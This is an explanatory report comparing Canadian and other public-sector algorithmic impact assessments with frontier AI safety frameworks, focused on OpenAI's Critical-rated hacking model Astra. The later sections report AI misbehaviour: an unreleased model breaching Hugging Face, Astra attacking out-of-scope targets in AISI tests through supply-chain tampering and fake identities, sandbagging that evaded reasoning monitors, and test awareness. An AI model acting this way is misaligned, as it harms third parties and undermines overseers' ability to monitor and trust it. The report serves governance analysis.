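# Affected communities and impact assessment in the governance of frontier AI risk

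## Two ways of judging the risk of an AI system

Public agencies and AI companies try to judge the risk of an AI system before they put it to use, but their methods differ. Agencies that automate decisions about benefits, schooling or policing may carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review, normally before use, of how an automated system may affect people. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, rely on expert evaluation, in which technical specialists inside or outside the company test a model and judge the results. Advocates of impact assessment have long wanted it to give a voice to affected communities, groups of people who bear the effects of a system or a risk whether or not they use the system. Frontier evaluation has so far given these communities little role, and writers on AI governance disagree about whether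 it should include them.

### A benefits model and a hacking test

Employment Insurance is Canada's federal benefit for people out of work. When new information about a claim arrives, the department in charge recalculates the benefit. It has faced about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To cut the backlog, the department trained a machine-learning model on its claims data to predict whether a recalculation would raise a benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Officers concentrate on the claims where the model predicts a change, and the department closes the rest.

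Federal rules required the department to first complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada's AIA). Employment and Social Development Canada's completed form, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, appeared on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* in April 2024. The answers placed the model at Level 1, the lowest of four impact levels, where the rules require no peer review, notice to claimants or special approval. The worst case the department identified was that the model marks a file as unchanged when the claimant is owed a higher benefit. The department reported that the model was 90% accurate in identifying unchanged claims but did not report how often the worst case happens. Random spot checks may catch the error, and an officer will redo the calculation if the claimant inquires, but claimants who have heard nothing have little reason to inquire.

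The form also shows how much the assessment depends on the person filling it in. The department entered the same two sentences about officers' workload to explain why it expected little effect on claimants' rights and why it expected little effect on their equality, dignity and privacy. It answered "No" to whether its clients are particularly vulnerable. An association of unemployed workers might well have disputed that answer, but the department reported consulting no stakeholders outside the federal government. The five groups it listed were data governance, program policy, legal services, communications and the privacy office.

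The decision stayed inside the department too. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the senior official who runs the programme to complete and release the assessment before the system goes into production. The model is now in use and is one of nine systems that the department names on its page *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies to improve services*. The page is similar to an AI register, a public list describing the AI systems a government uses, but more limited.

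In the second case, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. By 1 September, after more tests, it said without qualification that Astra had this ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

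"Critical" is the higher of two capability levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This is the company's frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it does when a model reaches them. At the lower level, High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. At Critical, it must also have them during development, and it commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. These rules may soon change. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after another of its unreleased models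 had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI names academic researchers, independent domain experts, industry bodies and the US government as sources of feedback on which capabilities to worry about. In November 2026 it also let outside assessors work on site, as *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. The four it chose, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, are all technical organisations.

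In both cases, the organisation that wants the system also assesses it, and does not list the people a mistake would harm among those it consulted. The participatory and expert methods differ less in practice than on paper, but they still differ. Canadian officials had to consider how a decision would affect people whose files they held, and their form had a line for recording whether anyone outside government had given a view. OpenAI's staff had to consider what anyone could do with a model, and they relied on measurements of its performance.

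### Where impact assessment came from

The idea of assessing effects on the public before acting comes from environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and report the result in an environmental impact statement. The agency does this before it commits to the action, so that the public and outside experts can examine the plan. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) concede that these statements have "by no means solved" environmental degradation, but credit them with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and teaching the public about technically difficult projects.

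Reisman and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute in New York, credit the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who had already applied the model to software by proposing "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing. AI Now first proposed its version in February 2018, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), as a recommendation to a New York City task force that was about to consider how city agencies should be held accountable for their algorithms. The full report followed in April.

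Their procedure starts before an agency signs a contract. The agency publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", which is hard to get right because too broad a definition covers the spell-checker on a clerk's computer, and too narrow a one misses the program that assigns children to schools. It then discloses the systems it has or wants, assesses each for bias and for harm to affected communities, and plans how outside researchers will get access. Members of the public can then comment. If the agency ignores the rules or its assessment is deficient, people can take the matter to an oversight body or a court. Their proposal would let such a challenge stop a system that fails to benefit the communities concerned. They also suggested repeating the whole process regularly, for example every two years.

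Reisman and colleagues give the example of a predictive policing system in New Orleans that they think a prior assessment could have stopped. The data company Palantir gave the city's police its software for free, so the deal never came before the city council in the usual way. Reporters exposed the arrangement in early 2018, and the mayor's office let the contract lapse. Reisman and colleagues argue that a prior assessment would have led to a more rigorous review and perhaps an outright rejection. That is plausible but untested, and they worried that without a right of challenge, agencies could treat the assessment as a box to tick and forget.

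Governments have adopted the name "impact assessment" more readily than the full procedure. The 2021 paper *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* calls Canada's procedure a "checklist-style version" and notes a 2019 bill in the US Congress that would have extended the duty to large companies. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department completes the questionnaire at the start of design and again before production, then publishes the final result. The instructions include no comment period between the draft and the decision. The environmental model had a comment period that let outsiders speak while the decision could still change, but the Employment Insurance claimants had none.

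### How a capability test works

In a capability test, evaluators give a model tasks that stand in for the ability they worry about. To test hacking, for example, they might give it programs with hidden flaws to find and exploit. They record a score, such as the share of flaws it exploits, and compare it with a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers safeguards or a halt to development. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer applies the safeguard tied to it, such as tighter security around the model's files or limits on who may use it. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

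Evaluators have to judge whether a score means that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking describes a model that can build working attacks on unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. Evaluators can't put many real critical systems into a test set, so they have to infer that ability from performance on substitutes. A low score can also be misleading, because the evaluators may not have pushed the model hard enough, or the model may have underperformed in the test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI says its response to sandbagging is to find a way of testing that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. The company's August statement that it "cannot rule out" the ability is what one would expect from this kind of evidence.

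AI models' hacking ability is no longer confined to test sets. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI released a specialised hacking model to a small group of vetted customers. According to OpenAI, its researchers had already used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity.

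A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone is prepared to tolerate. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition specifies severity but not how likely such harm may be before the company has to act. Testing cannot determine that limit, because evaluators can estimate the likelihood of harm but have no special knowledge of how much risk other people should accept.

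### Informing, consulting, convening and sharing control

Proposals to "involve the public" in decisions about AI can mean very different things. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) provides the standard way of telling them apart. Sherry Arnstein, who had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, ranked the ways officials dealt with residents by how much power the residents got. Her ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation at all. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, let people hear and speak, but she called them tokenism. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people power over the outcome.

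Informing means telling people what is happening. Arnstein thought it could be the most important first step, but she saw it go wrong in Providence, Rhode Island. Officials there wanted to put four small playgrounds in the white part of a neighbourhood and two in the black part, though the population was evenly split. When black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical answer about costs per square foot. Most residents did not understand it, and they endorsed the plan. The publication of Canada's form and of OpenAI's posts about Astra both count as informing.

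Consultation means asking people for their views while someone else makes the decision. Arnstein distrusted consultation on its own because nothing obliges officials to act on what they hear. But her own examples are more mixed. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed lessons in consumer skills because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Only the residents knew that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. Once they explained this, the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

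Arnstein was harder on surveys. In her account, poor mothers kept telling researchers they wanted playgrounds because nobody had told them that free prepaid health insurance was an option. A citizens' panel is one remedy. Organisers pick a group by lot or quota to resemble the public, and the group hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Arnstein's ladder has no rung for such panels, but by her test one that only recommends would sit at placation, where people may advise but officials keep the right to decide. That seems slightly unfair, because she had in mind a few poor people hand-picked for a board, and a lottery takes the choice of members away from officials. A lottery does not address her other complaint, that such members answer to no constituency. A panel that resembles the whole public may also include few people from an affected community.

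Shared control means that outsiders hold part of the decision-making power. In Philadelphia, residents rejected the city's application for Model Cities money and rewrote its section on participation. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month to hire their own staff, and the power to hold back any plan until the city had negotiated their objections. The city council kept the final veto. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five cities in the program shared power to any significant degree, and all but one of those did so only after angry demands from residents.

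Participation here means any arrangement that gives people outside the deciding body a part in a decision, from consultation to shared control. Informing them is not enough. Arnstein knew that her ladder of participation was crude. She wrote that a real-world ladder might have 150 rungs, and that neither the powerless nor the powerful are a single bloc. She also assumed that the people affected belong to a neighbourhood. She found that partnership worked best where residents had an organised base to which their leaders answered.

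### Speculative and global risk

People exposed to frontier risk are hard to identify. A benefits department can write to its claimants, but nobody holds a list of the people whom an attack through a flaw in Firefox would hurt, and they live in every country. The harm may also be speculative, meaning that there are too few past cases to estimate its frequency from records. OpenAI's framework selects for risks of this kind, because it tracks a capability most closely only if the outcome it threatens is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way with the tools of 2021. Some speculative risks will become more familiar as incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which had an identifiable victim, slowly build up a record, but there is still no such record for attacks that kill thousands of people.

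People disagree about whether methods built for known systems and identifiable people can inform decisions about risks that are speculative and global. Some argue that they can, and that affected communities should have a formal role in decisions about frontier AI because they bear the consequences and know things that developers do not. Others would leave frontier risk to expert evaluators, because judging it takes technical skill and access to models that the public does not have. A third view is that experts should estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, and the public should decide how much of that risk to accept.

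## What impact-assessment and AI-register rules require

Governments that assess algorithms before using them offer the nearest working model for consulting people about AI. Officials in Canada, the Netherlands, the European Union and the United States are required, or at least advised, to consider the people a system may affect, and they often have to publish something afterwards. But they rarely have to consult those people and almost never have to reply to them. Canada's rules deserve the closest look because they award points for consultation, which makes it possible to calculate how much it counts.

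### Canada's questionnaire

A department must complete Canada's AIA when a system makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning a decision by an authorised official that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives examples such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit, who may enter Canada and which drugs may go on sale. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes AI that plays no part in such decisions.

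The Directive also excludes systems that are still in a test environment. That makes sense for a benefits model, which cannot hurt a claimant until someone runs it on a real claim, but it would make less sense for a frontier model, which can cause harm before release. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face was still unreleased.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends that a team with mixed expertise complete the questionnaire, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps the department takes to reduce the risk. Employment and Social Development Canada used a shorter version, with about 80 questions, for its Employment Insurance model, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* listed the time needed as 35 minutes or more.

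Each answer can add points, up to a maximum for each area. As of October 2025 the maximums were as follows.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 65 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **75** |

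Questions about data can add slightly more to the risk score than questions about effects on people. According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, the Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging how significant it is relative to the others, and the use of personal data adds points. Like a capability threshold, the form therefore contains value judgements before any department uses it.

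The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions prepared for the latest revision. In the impact area, officials rate how badly a decision could affect people's rights and freedoms, equality, privacy, health and economic interests. Each rating runs from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and officials must explain their choice in writing. They also state how long the effects could last and whether they can be reversed.

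Officials must answer several questions that affected people are well placed to help with, including whether some clients will suffer the worst effects and whether clients, journalists, auditors or parliamentary committees have already complained about the service. But officials can answer these questions without consulting anyone affected.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials who do not know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But for risk questions, it slightly rewards departments for not finding out. A department that does not know how long a wrongful refusal would affect someone gets the lowest score for duration. Talking to people who have been through a refusal might well give it an answer, and a higher risk score.

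The department completes the assessment at the start of design and again before production, to check that its answers match the system it built. After publication, it must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. For example, the Government of Canada released an entry on the Open Government Portal in November 2025 for a model that helps immigration officials assess applications to extend study permits, and last modified it in March 2026.

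### What each impact level requires

The impact level depends on the risk score as a percentage of 169. A score of up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and above 75% is Level IV (very high). A table in the Directive sets the duties for each level.

Under the 2023 text of that table, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a department with a Level II system must post a plain-language notice wherever it deals with clients and have an expert review the system. Level I and II systems may make decisions with no human directly involved. At Level III, a human must make the final decision, the department must publish a description of the system, and the deputy head, the department's top civil servant, must approve its use. At Level IV, the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, must give that approval instead,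 and the department needs at least two expert reviewers instead of one. The government has since amended the Directive, but its current guidance still ties peer review and human involvement to the level.

Peer review is the main outside check on the department's answers. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the reviewer starts by checking the answers against the evidence and confirming the impact level. If the answers and evidence do not match, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production.

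The department chooses the reviewers. They can come from universities, other governments, contractors or civil society, including advocacy groups and labour unions, so an association of unemployed workers could in principle supply one. But a reviewer needs at least five years of relevant work experience, or a mix of education and experience that the department accepts, and must be able to get a security clearance. The guide recommends but does not require including people from affected groups "where possible".

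Under the guide, the department responds to the reviewer's final report by either listing the changes it will make or giving its reasons for rejecting a recommendation. Publishing the response is optional. Canada's rules thus provide for a reply to expert reviewers, but not to claimants or claimants' associations that take part in a consultation.

### What the fourth review changed

The government reviews the Directive every two years, and the fourth review led to amendments on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes their aims as greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and more consistency with other policies. One change requires departments to approve their assessments when they review and update them, which makes it harder for a named senior official to claim not to have known what the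 form contained.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft whose proposals may not all have survived, would require departments to test systems for accuracy and human rights breaches as well as bias. Departments would also have to record client complaints, unexpected effects and cases where an official overrode the system, and use those records to fix problems. Before a system goes into production, the responsible official would have to send the Secretariat a summary of how it meets the Directive. The final version seems to have kept this last duty, since the current guidance cites a reporting rule with the same number as in the draft.

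Recording complaints gives affected people a way into the process, but only after something has gone wrong. The draft required departments to consult two groups before launch, qualified experts and the department's own lawyers. It also dropped an older duty to release source code that the government owns, which would leave outsiders with less to examine. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat justified this by saying that no other government source code has to be released any more.

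The review also proposed banning some uses outright, such as police action against people based only on a predicted crime score. A ban applies whatever a use scores on the questionnaire, so somebody must decide in advance which harms are unacceptable. Officials drafted the list of proposed bans and then asked for comments on it.

The government consults widely on the Directive itself, but it has been less willing to make departments seek outside views on particular systems. For the third review, in 2022, it heard from more than 30 stakeholder groups, and its roundtables included the Canadian Human Rights Commission, unions and networks of federal employees from disadvantaged groups.

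### What consultation is worth in points

Four questions in the questionnaire's consultation section are worth 10 points in total. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance does not identify them, but they are presumably the section's four yes-or-no questions about whom the department has consulted. One covers other parts of the federal government, and the other three cover people outside it: external groups of any kind, the clients the system will affect most, and the clients or communities it will harm.

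A "yes" on external groups means little by itself, because a department could probably give that answer after talking only to a software company. The Government of Canada's list of possible partners includes industry, academia and governments elsewhere, as well as clients, Indigenous organisations and the general public. Only the question about harmed "clients or communities" covers affected communities in full, including people who never deal with the department. A department that answers "no" to that question has to explain why it did not consult the clients, but the follow-up does not mention communities.

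At the design stage, the questions are about planned consultation, so a department can answer that it will consult. Before production, the same questions cover what it actually did. Officials must also record the stage at which each consultation took place, tick the kinds of concern that people raised, such as accuracy or surveillance, and explain how they "documented, analyzed and addressed" the feedback. "No" and "unsure" are acceptable answers if the department explains them, so a department that consulted nobody has less to account for publicly than one that consulted someone.

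If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, its risk score falls by 15%; otherwise the score stays the same.

A department needs 60 of the 75 points, or 80%, to qualify for the discount. Consultation accounts for 10 points, so a department that consults nobody, inside or outside government, can still earn 65 and qualify. For example, a raw risk score of 90 out of 169 is 53%, which puts a system at Level III. The 15% discount removes 13.5 points and leaves 76.5, or about 45%, which is Level II. The discount lowers any raw score from 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II.

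Under the 2023 table, dropping a level means the department in this example no longer needs a human to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve the system. It qualified for the lower level through safeguards such as audit trails, data checks and privacy measures. These may be good safeguards, but the department could have qualified without speaking to anyone the system will judge.

Consultation does affect the outcome for departments that do less well elsewhere. A department with no consultation points needs 60 of the 65 points for other measures, while one with all 10 needs only 50. Points for consultation and other safeguards are therefore interchangeable, so a department that consults its clients can skip some testing of its data, although neither clients nor officials would probably see that as the purpose of consultation.

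There is still a case for the design, because departments would have a stronger reason to hold token meetings if the points for consultation were much higher. The published explanation for a "no" may influence departments more than the points do, since a journalist or an advocacy group can quote it. Studies of consultation in practice would be needed to show whether either one changes what departments do.

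### Registers of government AI

Canada published its first AI register on 28 November 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) counts more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, from early research projects to tools in daily use. The register covers much more than Canada's AIA because it includes AI that plays no part in administrative decisions. It leaves out AI built into low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers, a distinction that Reisman and colleagues found hard to draw for New York's agencies.

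The first version of the Government of Canada's AI register gives each system's purpose, a description, its current or intended use, and whether the government built or bought it, among other details. In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the government had promised a register that would also explain how each model was trained, who is accountable for it, how its owners measure success, and what they do about bias, privacy and security.

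Between January and March 2026, the public could suggest improvements to the register through an online form. The government marked the commitment complete in June, although its report on the responses was not due until the autumn. The form asked for comments on the register's content and features, not on the systems listed in it. Still, because the register includes early-stage projects, a group that reads it could learn of a system while there is time to object.

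Older registers in Europe give more information about how officials control each system. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched theirs together in September 2020. For each system, they described the data, how the system processes it, the steps taken against discrimination, human oversight and how risks are handled. Helsinki also invited residents to send feedback. The Dutch national register, which opened in December 2022, has fields for a system's purpose and impact, the considerations behind using it, its legal basis, human intervention, and any impact assessments the organisation has done.

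The United Kingdom made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central departments in 2024. This template has a short summary for the general public and a longer part for specialists, which covers how people can appeal, what could go wrong and which impact assessments the department completed.

These fields would help a person who already suspects that a system has treated them badly find out what data it used, who is responsible and where to complain. But none of the registers has a main heading for consultation, so a reader will usually have to check the underlying assessment to find out whether anyone consulted the people affected.

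### Who must be asked elsewhere

The Government of the Netherlands' *Fundamental rights and algorithm impact assessment* (FRAIA, 2022) structures a discussion among the officials responsible for an algorithm. Unlike Canada's tool, it does not produce a score that officials could improve through a deduction.

FRAIA has four parts, each with a list of suggested roles. Domain experts, legal advisers and project leaders appear in all four, while interest groups and a "citizen panel" appear in only one, so affected people have a named but small place in the process. The organisation that commissions the algorithm remains responsible for the assessment.

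Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires public bodies and private providers of public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. Firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. They must all describe the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms those groups face, the arrangements for human oversight, and what happens if a harm occurs, including how people can complain.

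Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not require deployers to consult affected groups. A recital, which explains the law without creating duties, says only that deployers "could" involve representatives of those groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required most deployers to involve representatives of affected people as far as possible and to give bodies such as equality authorities six weeks to respond, but the final law left this out.

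The Act requires deployers to report the results of their assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the rules. Public bodies must also enter a summary in an EU database. A person later subject to a significant decision can demand an explanation of the AI's role in it. The Act therefore entitles affected people to an answer about their own case after it is decided, but not about whether to use the system.

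None of this applies yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that Article 27 covers.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, gives more detailed guidance on how to consult people. In 2024 it adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors first gather information about the system and its setting. They then identify who could be affected, consider how their own background may limit what they see, set an aim for engaging with those people and choose a method to suit it. Next they judge each possible harm by its scale, how many people it would reach, whether it is reversible and how probable it is. Finally they plan how to reduce the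 risks, and they revisit the assessment as the system changes.

HUDERIA is the only one of these tools that sets out separate steps for choosing whom to consult. These steps come before the judgement of risk, so what people report can alter that judgement. But HUDERIA is guidance, and it gives nobody a right to be heard or to get a reply. The treaty it supports, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, requires the countries that join it to ensure that risk management considers the views of people whose rights may be affected, but only "where appropriate".

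In the United States, federal agencies follow a memorandum, M-25-21, that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Before using "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide on benefits, an agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment. Where appropriate, it must also seek and consider feedback from end users and the public. The agency does not have to reply to the people who gave feedback, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a particular system.

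The 2024 memorandum that this one replaced was more specific. Agencies had to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about systems that could affect people's rights, and if an agency concluded that a use would do more harm than good, it was not supposed to go ahead. The new memorandum refers to "end users" instead of "affected communities." The end user of a system that screens benefit claims may be the caseworker, so an agency could collect plenty of feedback from end users without hearing from any claimants.

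## What frontier safety rules require, and who is heard

Developers write most of the rules that govern the release of their own frontier models. Laws in the European Union and California now build on these rules, but each developer still sets its own thresholds, invites the outside testers and decides whether to release the model. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its highest capability level, and the published record shows who supplied evidence at each step, who decided, and what the public learned in time.

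### From the warning to the designation

OpenAI published its warning about Astra on 7 August 2026, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. The post included no scores and did not name the experts behind the assessment. It listed steps OpenAI had already taken, such as pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. OpenAI also promised that government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" would test the model. Outsiders had 27 days' notice before the release, more than Canada's rules guarantee for a benefits system, but OpenAI did not invite comments.

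OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face breach and the Astra warning as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the breach and held back one large training run until 28 August. It wrote the new security requirements for that run and decided for itself that the run met them.

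A model is rated Critical if it can either build working attacks on unknown flaws in well-protected systems, as described earlier, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI's staff first tested Astra on a public benchmark, where it got full marks. They suspected that it had seen some of the benchmark's flaws during training, so they built a second test from more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In-house experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising for safety but giving no hints. Astra found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it first succeeded against a version of the browser that lacked some of the normal protections, and needed another 12 hours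 to succeed against the official release.

The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 hacking tasks on real software and hardware. Astra completed 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither model solved any task in the hardest group. Since both of OpenAI's conditions concern hardened targets, Irregular's results alone might have left Astra at the lower level, High. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' tests and chose the higher rating, although this delayed its product and restricted who could use it. That counts in favour of letting developers judge, at least in this case.

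On 1 September, OpenAI told the public in a single post that it had rated Astra Critical and that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the condition its framework sets for release. It released the model two days later.

### Who contributed to the release decision

OpenAI published the system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, with the model on 3 September. Besides Irregular, OpenAI names several outside contributors. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined whether Astra would stay within its instructions. Four private companies tried to get round the safeguards. OpenAI also surveyed 14 outside experts when it set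 provisional pass marks for its new biology tests, and convened 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders for two days to prepare for models more dangerous than Astra.

OpenAI's leadership approved the release on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and both relied on an internal report about the safeguards. OpenAI published only a summary of that report in the system card because some of the rest could help attackers. Canadian departments have less reason for secrecy, since a full account of how a benefits model works would be much less useful to a criminal.

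The three disasters OpenAI planned against were a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. The people at risk would include households that lose power and customers who can't reach their money. OpenAI names no electricity company, bank or consumer body that helped it think through these scenarios. A power company's engineers, for example, might know how long a region could cope without its control systems, which a test of Astra's hacking skill cannot show.

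The outside experts who were consulted had little time. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and could read the model's written reasoning on only two of them. In about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers and users intend. OpenAI published the warning and released the model.

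OpenAI also accepted a known loss of oversight. The company monitors its models partly by having another AI system read their reasoning, and Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's had. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI went ahead because other tests suggested that Astra was less likely to break safety rules. It promised not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that its models behave well, but did not say what the limit was. Technical tests can measure the decline, but deciding whether a release's benefits justify it is a judgement about other people's risk.

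Publication led to at least one improvement. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card's section on alignment to explain that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The revision was useful to readers but came too late to inform the release decision.

OpenAI's customers had the clearest way to object. OpenAI warned that extra safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including network defense. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a paused task and let it continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops. Security professionals can verify their identity and apply for wider access. These options don't help a volunteer who maintains free software that Astra might attack without any customer asking it to.

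### What the UK government's testers found

AISI simulated that situation before the release. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and watched whether the model went after targets outside the exercise. In some runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people build into their own products, and used fake identities to win the trust of the simulated developers. According to AISI's summary in the system card, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly.

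AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI found that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra's figure is more than twice the 12% that the system card implies, probably because AISI had changed the test or the way it counted.

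The summary in the system card left out AISI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, so anyone who read only the system card would not have known that OpenAI and the government's testers disagreed on whether Astra was safer than the older model. OpenAI had told the public that Astra was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's own trap test, Sol went for an off-limits target in 56% of runs and Astra never did. AISI ranked Sol ahead of Astra. The results could both be right if Astra obeys explicit restrictions better than Sol but oversteps more when its instructions leave a gap, and the sharp fall in attacks when AISI clarified the instructions suggests this. AISI also cautioned that Astra may have attacked because it had noticed that the targets were simulated.

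Outside testers can create risks too. AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of the institute's own hacking evaluations.

The order of events was similar with the next version. On 1 December AISI reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a configuration error had given the models an easier starting point than intended.

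GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on the market for two weeks, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report from the Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber. The British Prime Minister saw AISI's test results before the public. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences urgently and warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. Hospitals, councils and companies therefore had to spend money responding to a release decision they had no part in, in the same week that a cyberattack was keeping UK benefit claimants from using online services.

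### What company frameworks promise

OpenAI's procedure is one version of a common pattern. In a December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' policies, METR found that all describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and nine say when or how often they will evaluate their models. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, even though a threshold is of little use if the tests underestimate the model. METR counts oversight by boards or third parties as accountability, so a company can have this element without hearing from anyone its models might harm.

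The policies most often cover biological weapons, hacking, and AI that automates AI research. Two companies also include harms that would be familiar to a Canadian official. Cohere's policy covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination on a large scale. A frontier safety framework can therefore address unfair treatment of particular groups, but most companies' frameworks do not.

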